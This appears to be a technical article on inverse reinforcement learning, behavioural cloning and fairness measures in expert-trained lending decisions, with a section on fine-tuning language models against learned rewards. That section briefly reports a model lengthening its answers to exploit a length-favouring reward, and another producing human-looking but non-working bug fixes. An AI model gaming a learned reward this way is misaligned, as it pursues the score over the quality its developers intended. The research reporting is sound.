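# Apprenticeship learning and inverse reinforcement learning: learning from expert decisions, and what becomes of the experts' biases

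## What learning from an expert's decisions involves

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to perform a task from the recorded decisions of someone who already performs it well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this indirectly. It infers a reward function, a score for how good each situation or action is, that would explain the expert's decisions. A further step then looks for the behaviour that collects the highest score. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives helicopter flight as an early and well-known use, in which researchers used a reward learned from an expert pilot's flying to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The same mathematics applies to the decisions of lenders, judges and doctors, which affect other people, and the records of those decisions may contain unfairness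 as well as skill.

A bank might want to train a system on the records of a loan officer who has decided ten thousand applications. Each record contains the application (income, employment, credit history), the officer's decision and, if the officer approved the loan, whether the borrower repaid. The bank could train the system to predict the officer's decision and make the same one, which is behavioural cloning. It could try to work out the officer's aims and build a system that pursues them, perhaps more consistently than the officer did. Or it could set aside the officer's judgement and train the system to predict repayment.

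A recorded outcome, such as repayment, is often a poor stand-in for what the decision was about, even though predicting it looks more objective than predicting an expert's opinion. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a child abuse hotline where call workers decide which reports deserve a home visit. The workers consider whether a child is at risk. Agencies have deployed models to help them, but these models predict only whether the authorities will eventually remove the child from the home. They can therefore give a low score to a family that needs another kind of help. The workers' decisions carry information about those families that the outcome labels lack.

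Removing the expert does not guarantee fair treatment either. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an American health care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a substitute for their needs. Black patients often incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm could rank a healthier white patient above a sicker Black one, even if no doctor's prejudice entered the training labels. But De-Arteaga and colleagues do not assume that experts are always right. Experts may agree because they are right or because they share a bias, and one cannot tell which from the data alone.

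Learning an expert's aims has its own literature. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed the problem, partly to model human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, provided the first algorithms. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used an inferred reward to produce a system that performs about as well as the expert.

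### States, actions and rewards

All of this work describes a decision problem as a Markov decision process, which has a handful of parts. For a driver they look like this:

- The **states** are the situations that can arise: which lane the car is in, how fast it is going, how far ahead the next car is.
- The **actions** are what the driver can do, such as braking or changing lane.
- The **transition probabilities** give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. Braking on a wet road usually ends in a slower car and now and then in a skid.
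- The **discount factor**, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts γ<sup>*t*</sup> times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.
- The **reward function** *R* assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state.

The definition usually also includes a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so any history that matters must be part of the state. For example, if a loan applicant missed payments three years ago, the model can use that fact only if the application includes it.

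A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Its value is the expected discounted total reward from following it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest value. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the designer instead supplies demonstrations, which record the states an expert faced and the actions the expert took, and the algorithm searches for a reward function under which those actions would be good choices.

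Why not simply write the reward function down? Abbeel and Ng remark that they can both drive competently and still could not specify a reward for "driving well". What people can usually do is list the considerations: keep a safe distance, keep up a reasonable speed, stay off the verge. These measured properties of a state are its features, φ<sub>1</sub>(*s*) to φ<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*), and the usual assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

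$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

The designer chooses the features, and the learner has to find the weights, which represent how the expert trades one consideration against another. A feature can be any function of the state, however complicated, so assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features is less restrictive than it seems. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every state-action pair, a weighted sum can express any reward function, though the learner then has a great many weights to estimate.

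Linearity has a consequence on which much of the field rests. Write the value of a policy as the expected discounted sum of rewards, with *s*<sub>*t*</sub> for the state at step *t*, and substitute the weighted sum:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] \\
&= w\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] \\
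&= w\cdot\mu(\pi)
\end{aligned}
$$

The weights are constants, so they move outside the expectation. This leaves μ(π), a list of *k* numbers called the policy's feature expectations. Each number is the average discounted total of one feature under the policy. The policy's value is the dot product of the weights and its feature expectations.

An invented example with two features illustrates the identity. The first feature is 1 when the car is too close to the one in front and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when the car is travelling at the speed limit and 0 otherwise. A patient driver is too close in one step out of ten and at the limit in five. A hurried driver is too close in four and at the limit in nine. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total of a feature is ten times its average per step, so the patient driver's feature expectations are (1, 5) and the hurried driver's are (4, 9). Under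 weights of −0.7 for closeness and 0.3 for speed, patient driving is worth −0.7 + 1.5 = 0.8 and hurried driving is worth −2.8 + 2.7 = −0.1. Under weights of −0.4 and 0.6, the order reverses, with patient driving worth 2.6 and hurried driving worth 3.8. An observer who sees a competent driver hurry therefore learns something about that driver's weights.

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are, so a learner can match an expert's performance without knowing the expert's weights.

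### Loans as one-step decisions

Loan decisions are the simplest kind of decision process, because approving or rejecting one application does not affect which one comes next. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a set of yes-or-no decisions this way. Each person's record is a state, the decision is the action, the next state is a fresh draw from the pool of records, and the discount factor is zero. Only the first term of the discounted sum therefore remains, so the feature expectations are plain averages over the applicants.

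The features now have to depend on the action as well as the state, since the officer does not choose who applies. The algebra stays the same. Suppose a refusal always scores zero, and a grant scores 0.6 if the applicant has a steady job, minus 0.4 for every missed payment. The best policy grants the loan whenever the total is above zero. An applicant with a steady job and one missed payment scores 0.2 and gets the loan, but a second missed payment lowers the score to −0.2, and the loan is refused. IRL works backwards from many such decisions to the 0.6 and the 0.4. The same methods therefore work for single decisions and for long sequences of them.

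The one-step description leaves things out. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe that refusing a loan to one family member may damage another's ability to repay, and that people may change their behaviour in response to how a lender decides. A model with γ = 0 cannot represent these effects. They also note that a lender has options besides granting or denying the loan, such as offering a longer one at lower interest, and that a system that learns only from grants and denials will never propose them.

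### Two meanings of "bias"

Mitchell and colleagues call "bias" an overloaded word and distinguish two kinds of bias in data. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is. Societal bias is present when the data accurately describe an unjust world. The survey *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses "bias" for any systematic departure from an intended target, without moral judgement: some biases are unfair, some are harmless, and engineers introduce some on purpose to offset others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects to purely statistical definitions. Its example is the algorithm of the Austrian public employment service, where "gender bias" refers to both a statistical error and the amplification of discrimination that women already faced.

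Those distinctions were made for data and algorithms. With a human expert, the line that matters most runs between systematic error and group bias.

An expert makes a systematic error when their choices depart from their own goals in a consistent way. For example, a loan officer who wants loans repaid may give far too much weight to last month's bank balance. The officer then turns away good borrowers who have just bought a car and accepts bad ones who have just had a windfall, and would regret these decisions if the error were pointed out. Group bias is treating members of one group worse than others whose relevant circumstances are the same. An officer shows group bias by requiring a higher income from immigrants than from other people whose applications are otherwise identical.

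Either fault can occur without the other. The bank-balance error may affect all groups equally. And the officer who demands more of immigrants may be making no error in the first sense if that officer wants to keep immigrants out, since the choices then serve the officer's goal. A method that removed every systematic error from such a record would leave the group bias in place, and an accurate inference of the officer's goals would include it.

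The two can also occur together. Mitchell and colleagues describe credit records that count only loans from formal banking institutions, although immigrant communities have, at least historically, relied more on informal loans. A loan officer who wants only to be repaid and trusts those records will regularly underrate immigrants who have repaid every informal loan they took. Here the group bias comes from an error, and correcting the error would remove it.

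### Measuring how a policy treats two groups

Detecting group bias requires a measure, and there are several. In an invented example, an officer decides on 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| of whom approved | 45 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 60 |
| of whom approved | 10 (25%) | 15 (25%) |
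| All approvals | 55 (55%) | 45 (45%) |

Let *D* = 1 stand for approval, *Y* = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and *G* for the group.

**Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates, P(*D* = 1 | *G* = 1) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = 2). The officer's decisions don't satisfy it, because the approval rates are 55% and 45%.

**Equal opportunity** requires equal approval rates among those who would repay: P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = 1) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = 2). The officer meets this requirement, approving 75% of those who would repay in each group.

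**Equalized odds** applies the same requirement to those who would default as well, so both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups. The officer meets this too, with a false positive rate of 25% in both groups.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. One of their objections is that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving people who would default. If the officer in the table approves ten more people in Group 2, all of whom would default, the approval rate is 55% in each group and demographic parity holds. Equal opportunity still holds, but equalized odds does not, because the officer now approves 42% of the defaulters in Group 2 and 25% in Group 1. Their other objection is that demographic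 parity rules out even a perfect predictor of repayment whenever the groups repay at different rates.

That second complaint is weaker than it looks, because it depends on taking the repayment rates as given. If past injustice produced those rates, a policy that follows them faithfully passes the injustice on. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias, and no measure that conditions on repayment can detect it. Equal opportunity is also difficult to apply in practice, because it requires knowing which of the refused applicants would have repaid. No bank knows that, because it sees repayment only on the loans it made (the problem of selective labels).

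Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that, in general, no policy satisfies every reasonable measure of fairness at once. They consider three conditions on scores that estimate a probability, such as the probability of repayment. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay. Balance for the positive class means that those who repay have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class means the same for those who default. The two balance conditions generalize equalized odds from yes-or-no decisions to scores. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups repay at the same rate.

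A few lines of arithmetic show why. Let *p* be the share of a group that repays, *x* the average score of its repayers and *y* the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*). Balance makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when 1 − *x* + *y* = 0. Then *y* = 0 and *x* = 1, which means the scores predict repayment perfectly.

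The officer in the table faces the same problem. Among approved applicants, 82% repay in Group 1 and 67% in Group 2, so approval indicates a different chance of repayment in each group. If the bank corrects this with calibrated scores, approved applicants get 0.82 in Group 1 and 0.67 in Group 2, and refused applicants get 0.33 and 0.18. But the people who would repay then have an average score of 0.70 in Group 1 and 0.55 in Group 2, so balance no longer holds. Approximate fairness does not help much either, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can nearly hold together only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' repayment rates are nearly equal.

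Critics of COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of being arrested again, showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true, and some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when the groups' re-arrest rates differ.

The theorem applies to scores however they are produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues state that it covers human decision-makers as well as algorithms. A conscientious loan officer who cannot predict repayment perfectly will violate at least one of the three conditions when rating applicants from two groups that repay at different rates. A single violation in that officer's record is therefore not enough to establish group bias.

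## Choosing whether to copy the decisions or infer the reward

Behavioural cloning is the simpler way to learn from an expert. Collect the records as pairs, each made up of a state and the action the expert took in it, fit a classifier that predicts the action from the state, and let the classifier make the decisions from then on. The usual way to fit it is to choose the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

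$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Copying the expert's decisions requires neither a reward function nor a model of how one state leads to another. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, emphasize that the expert's policy can be arbitrary, so the expert doesn't have to be good. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the early example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that copied human driving.

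### How small errors compound

A classifier normally faces test cases from the same source as its training data, but a cloned driver does not, because each of its actions affects what it sees next. If the car drifts slightly towards the verge, it enters a situation the human drivers were seldom in. The records therefore contain few examples of steering back, and the classifier is least reliable when the car needs correcting. The next action is then more likely to be wrong too, and the car moves further from anything the drivers demonstrated.

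Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task (the horizon), let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert in the states that the expert visits. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where π* is the expert's policy. Roughly, there are *T* steps at which the first mistake could happen, each with probability ε, and after a mistake the clone may pay the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*.

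Suppose a car makes a mistake at one step in a thousand and never gets back on the road afterwards. It spends an average of 4.9 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the time off the road. The bound is 10 steps for the shorter drive and 40 for the longer one. A classifier with the same error rate would average 0.1 mistakes on 100 unrelated cases and 0.2 on 200.

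In the one-step model, each loan decision is unrelated to the others. With *T* = 1 the bound is ε, so compounding error is no reason for a bank to avoid copying its loan officer's decisions.

### Asking the expert again

For longer tasks, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing examples. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

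1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the clone perform the task, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new clone on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The extra damage is then at most about *uT*ε, where ε now measures errors in the states the learned policies visit, and *u* is the most damage a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could bring the car back into its lane within a few steps, *u* is small and the damage grows in proportion to *T*. If one wrong turn puts the car in a river, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before.

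DAgger needs an expert willing to answer many questions, and a bank with ten thousand old files may not have one. It also doesn't correct the expert's bias, because an officer who demanded more of immigrants in the files will presumably do the same when asked again.

### When cloning does better than the old bound

For years the quadratic bound was the standard argument against cloning long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the problem came from how earlier work had analysed and trained the clone. They studied cloning with the log loss, which is the objective given above and the one that most practitioners already use. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

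$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and *R* is the range of the total reward. The horizon does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and a total reward between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

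The older analysis counted disagreements step by step, then multiplied by the horizon to allow for what might follow each one. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the clone disagrees with the expert anywhere in the whole task. The log loss summed over a demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would produce its whole sequence of actions, so minimizing the loss makes whole sequences likely. Disagreements can lower the total reward for a task by at most *R*, however early they begin.

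If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then *R* = *T* and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. People had thought linear growth was possible only if the learner could query the expert. Foster and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this in general, even one that queries the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone did not get worse as tasks got longer.

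These guarantees require that the set of candidate policies contain the expert's policy and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the dependence on the horizon comes back if the model cannot represent the expert. An expert who sometimes acts at random is also harder to copy, and when every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon. The comparison with DAgger also depends on whether the expert's work is counted in full demonstrations or in labeled states. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labeled states and proves that querying the expert can then beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

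Copying decisions is harder in robotics, because a steering angle or a motor torque can take any value in a range and the clone is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even if both the expert and the physical system are well behaved. Their result applies to smooth, deterministic learned policies, whatever algorithm produced them. More complicated policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

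The newest result is the most relevant to imperfect experts. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who follows a good policy but slips with probability η at each step, and a learner who wants to match the policy without the slips. If the learner has only recorded demonstrations, the number needed grows as (1 − η)<sup>−*T*</sup>, where *T* is the number of steps in the task. An expert who slips one time in ten completes a 100-step task without a slip about once in 38,000 attempts, so in the worst case the recordings hardly ever show the situations an expert would reach without slipping. If the learner can query the expert, the number of rounds needed grows only as a power of *T*.

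The same trick can remove a bias only if the bias is occasional. When the form of the expert's slips is unknown, the guarantee requires η(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the largest share of the slips that can fall on any one action. Slips that always take the same form have ρ = 1, so they must affect fewer than half of the decisions. An officer who consistently holds immigrants to a higher standard does not meet this condition, and the learner treats that standard as the officer's policy.

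### What an inferred reward adds

A reward function can often be specified with far fewer numbers than the policy it explains, so estimating it usually takes less data. A driving policy has to give an action for every traffic situation, but a planner can generate those actions from a few weights on speed and closeness to other cars. In a gridworld (a simulated task of moving between squares), Abbeel and Ng's method needed far fewer demonstrations than mimicry did to match the expert.

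A reward can also remain useful after a change that makes the old actions useless. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of learning to navigate a city from an expert's routes, where a clone might learn to turn right at one intersection. If the city closes that street, the clone's rule no longer works, but a planner with the new map can still use a reward for short journeys to find a good route.

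That advantage is hard to get because the reward can rarely be identified from the record of the expert's decisions. If a driver always takes the coast road, which is both the fastest route and the prettiest, a reward for speed and a reward for views fit the record equally well. But when roadworks slow the coast road, the best route is different under each reward, and the learner can't tell from the old record which is right. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that this ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

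If conditions stay the same, the ambiguity matters much less, but the reward is also much less useful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, with fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, cloning already provides enough information to compare any two policies by the expert's standards. The proof relies on a model of how the expert's choices reflect the reward. The exact reward is needed only to predict behaviour under changed conditions or to interpret the reward itself. IRL is therefore most useful for these two purposes, which are also where choosing the wrong one of several possible rewards does the most harm.

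The remaining advantage of inferring a reward is that it can be easier to interpret. A person can read a short list of weights and object to one of them, which is much harder with a neural network that maps applications to decisions. For single decisions, this may be the only difference between the methods. Suppose a loan officer approves an application with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*w*·φ</sup>), so that better applications succeed more often. Estimating the weights *w* from the officer's past decisions is IRL under an assumption of noisy rationality, but it is also ordinary logistic regression, a common classifier. A clone that takes the more likely action approves whenever *w*·φ is positive, and so does a system that maximizes the inferred reward. Both make the same decision on every application, so an unfair weight does the same harm in both.

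### What it costs

To test whether a candidate reward explains the expert's behaviour, the learner has to work out how someone pursuing that reward would behave, which requires either a model of the environment or the freedom to try actions in it. Many IRL methods repeat this step each time they adjust the reward, so they solve a reinforcement learning problem many times, whereas cloning solves one prediction problem. Without a model or any interaction, IRL also loses its main technical advantage over cloning, because Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential lower bound applies to both.

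IRL also requires a theory of how the expert's choices relate to the expert's aims. If the learner assumes that a short-sighted expert maximizes reward, it will mistake the results of short-sighted choices for things the expert wanted. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relaxes the assumption of a near-perfect expert, but still warns that reward learning can inherit the biases and systematic errors in demonstrations. Cloning inherits them too, but it does not involve inferring what the expert was trying to do.

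### Language models

Developers of language models face the same choice. After training a model on large amounts of text, they usually fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this closely related to behavioural cloning, and Sun and van der Schaar treat it as behavioural cloning. In their description, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds that token to the text. Developers know this transition exactly, so they don't have to model the environment, which removes one of the main difficulties of IRL. The missing part of the decision process is the reward.

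*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows that cloning and IRL have similar training objectives. Both maximize the probability of the expert's answers, but IRL also requires the policy to be optimal for some reward, which puts one optimization inside another. The paper cites cloning's quadratic bound as a reason to use IRL despite this added complexity. That reason is weaker than it used to be, because supervised fine-tuning uses the log loss and the same parameters for every token, and Foster and colleagues' better guarantee can apply under those conditions.

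Experiments provide stronger evidence. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a model to compare an expert's answer with a generated one and pick out the expert's, and rewarded the answering model whenever it chose the wrong one. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, used as the reward a separate judge's estimate of the probability that an answer came from the reference set. Both judges keep training as the answers improve. The table compares the results with supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers and with reinforcement learning that uses an automatic checker.

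| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Four-digit multiplication (Bou and colleagues) | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code (Bou and colleagues) | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Chemical formulas (Bou and colleagues) | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

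Most of these gaps are large, but they don't show that a learned reward captures the expert's aims better in general. The demonstrations contained only final answers, so fine-tuning on them teaches a model to answer at once, while a reward for the final answer lets it reason first. Cai and colleagues' puzzle results fit this explanation. The fine-tuned model scored 40.7% regardless of its token limit, while the model trained on the learned reward scored 33.1% with 256 tokens and 61.3% with 4,096. Bou and colleagues suggest that the chemistry task, where fine-tuning did better, depends less on explicit reasoning.

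The method also works on tasks that have no checker, such as writing poems. Poems by Cai and colleagues' largest model beat expert poems in 25.0% of comparisons when the model was trained this way, and in 5.9% after fine-tuning. Another language model judged the comparisons.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, got a different result when they trained a model to fix bugs using human repairs. A reward learned only from those repairs taught the model to make small, human-looking edits, but the repaired programs were no more likely to work. When they multiplied the learned reward by the result of automatic tests, the success rate rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. They think the learned reward captured edit size but not correctness because edit size is visible in the demonstrations, whereas correctness is only implicit. The size of the judge may also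 matter. Theirs started as a copy of the model it was judging, and Bou and colleagues got much better results on the coding puzzles from a large judge than from a small one. Either way, a reward learned like this picks up whatever most easily separates the expert's work from the model's, which may not be what makes the expert's work good.

Most of these rewards are neural networks, so they lose the advantage of being readable. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, kept the reward readable by basing it on eight features of an answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. They compared each trained model with the original in head-to-head contests. Supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations won 79.0% of them, the learned reward alone won 72.1%, and fine-tuning followed by the learned reward won 85.8%. With only 500 demonstrations,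 the learned reward alone did better than fine-tuning, winning 64.6% against 57.9%. Another language model wrote the demonstrations and a third judged the contests, so these results are weak evidence about learning from human experts.

The readable weights helped explain why answers grew longer in one run, where Wiliński and colleagues fitted the reward once and kept it fixed. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Length had a large positive coefficient, so the model could raise its score by writing more. Refitting the reward during training kept answers near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%.

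### Which to use

For language models, a reasonable default is to fine-tune first and then add a learned reward, particularly when the task requires reasoning that the demonstrations leave out. For other decisions, the choice depends mostly on the data, whether conditions will change, and whether anyone needs to examine the aims.

| Data available | Will conditions change? | Must someone inspect the aims? | Reasonable choice |
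|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | No | No | Clone, using the log loss |
| Records, and an expert who can answer questions | No | No | Clone, then query the expert with DAgger if errors compound |
| Records of single decisions | No | Yes | Infer a reward from a few named features |
| Records of long tasks, and a model or simulator | No | Yes | Infer a reward, and check which other rewards fit equally well |
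| Records, and a model of the new conditions | Yes | Either | Infer a reward, and test it in the new conditions |
| Records only | Yes | Either | Collect new demonstrations before relying on either method |

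## Inferring a reward with the original apprenticeship-learning algorithm

Inferring a reward requires a way to tell whether a candidate reward explains the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell gave one in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began with the easiest case, in which the expert acts optimally and the learner knows the expert's entire policy and all the transition probabilities.

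### Which rewards explain a policy

Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state has the name *a*<sub>1</sub>. Let *P*<sub>*a*</sub> be a table whose row *i* gives the probability of each next state after action *a* in state *i*, and let *R* list the rewards of the states. The value of a state under the expert's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so the list of values *V* satisfies

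$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

The policy is optimal if, in every state, *a*<sub>1</sub> leads on average to at least as much value as any other action would. That gives one inequality for each state *i* and each other action *a*:

$$\big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

A reward explains the policy if and only if it satisfies all of these inequalities. If a driver on a two-lane road can choose either lane at each step and always chooses the right lane, the inequalities reduce to *R*<sub>right</sub> ≥ *R*<sub>left</sub>. Rewards of 1 for the right lane and 0 for the left satisfy this, as do 1 and −100, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Such a reward is useless because it explains any expert's policy.

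Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, picture each inequality as a point in space and a reward as a plane through the origin that must have all the points on one side. If the points surround the origin, no plane works, and only a reward of zero explains the policy. If all the points lie strictly on one side of some plane, they still do when the plane is tilted slightly, so infinitely many rewards explain the policy. In the borderline case, every plane that works touches at least one point, so under every reward that fits, some other action ties with the expert's. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can then determine whether any nonzero reward fits.

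To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell looked for one that sets the expert's policy apart from the alternatives as sharply as possible. As Komanduru and Honorio restate it, their linear program is

$$\max_R \;\sum_i \min_{a \neq a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda \sum_i |R(i)|$$

subject to the inequalities above and to |*R*(*i*)| ≤ *R*<sub>max</sub> in every state. The first sum measures how much the expert would lose, state by state, by taking the next-best action. The second is a penalty that favours simple rewards, with zeros in most states. The cap is there because otherwise one could improve the score for ever by multiplying the reward by a larger number.

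In the two-lane example, with a cap of 1, the first sum is 2(*R*<sub>right</sub> − *R*<sub>left</sub>). The program returns 1 for the right lane and −1 for the left if λ is below 2, but zero for both if λ is above 2, even though the driver's behavior is the same. A driver who slightly prefers the right lane and one who is terrified of the left would also leave identical records, so the program would infer the same reward for both. The program's criteria are sensible, but the designer chose them, and they determine a good part of the inferred reward.

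### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng wanted only to match the expert's performance, and bringing the learner's feature expectations close to the expert's is enough to do that.

They assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the expert's weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. They also assume that the learner can compute the best policy for any reward it is given. They do not assume that the expert is optimal, only that the expert is trying to be. The algorithm goes as follows:

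1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ<sub>*E*</sub>, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations.
2. Start a list with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, *t*.
4. If *t* is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 3.

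In symbols, step 3 computes

$$t = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1}\; \min_j \; w \cdot \big(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_j)\big)$$

where ‖*w*‖<sub>2</sub> is the ordinary length of the list of weights. This is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It guesses a reward that would make the expert look better than everything tried so far, and step 5 then produces a policy that does as well as possible on that reward. The calculation is the same as for a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest gap between two sets of points. Here one set contains only the expert.

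When the loop ends, the learner has a list of policies, and whatever the expert's weights are, at least one of these policies comes within ε of the expert's value. The designer can test the policies and choose one, and needs to examine at most *k* + 1 of them, where *k* is the number of features. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each run and following it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the policies' feature expectations, weighted by these probabilities. A short calculation gives the probabilities that bring this average closest to μ<sub>*E*</sub>, which is then at most ε away.

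Why is that enough? Let *w*\* be the expert's true weights and π̃ the learned policy. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
|w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| &= |w^* \cdot (\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E)| \\
&\le \|w^*\|_2 \,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \\
&\le 1 \cdot \varepsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The third holds because the Euclidean length of the weight vector is at most the sum of its entries' absolute values, which is at most 1 by assumption.

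This proof does not use the weights from step 3. The guarantee holds for every permitted set of weights, so it would still hold if the weights from step 3 were all wrong.

It also holds for weights that nobody would choose. In the one-step model of lending, suppose that one feature is 1 when the decision is to approve an immigrant and 0 otherwise. If immigrants make up 20% of applicants and the officer approves 30% of them, the feature's expectation under the officer's decisions is 0.06. A policy that matches it on the same pool of applicants must also approve 30% of immigrants, whatever the officer's reasons were. If the designer leaves the feature out, the algorithm doesn't directly require the learner to match that rate, and the learner may approve immigrants more or less often than the officer did.

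### A worked example

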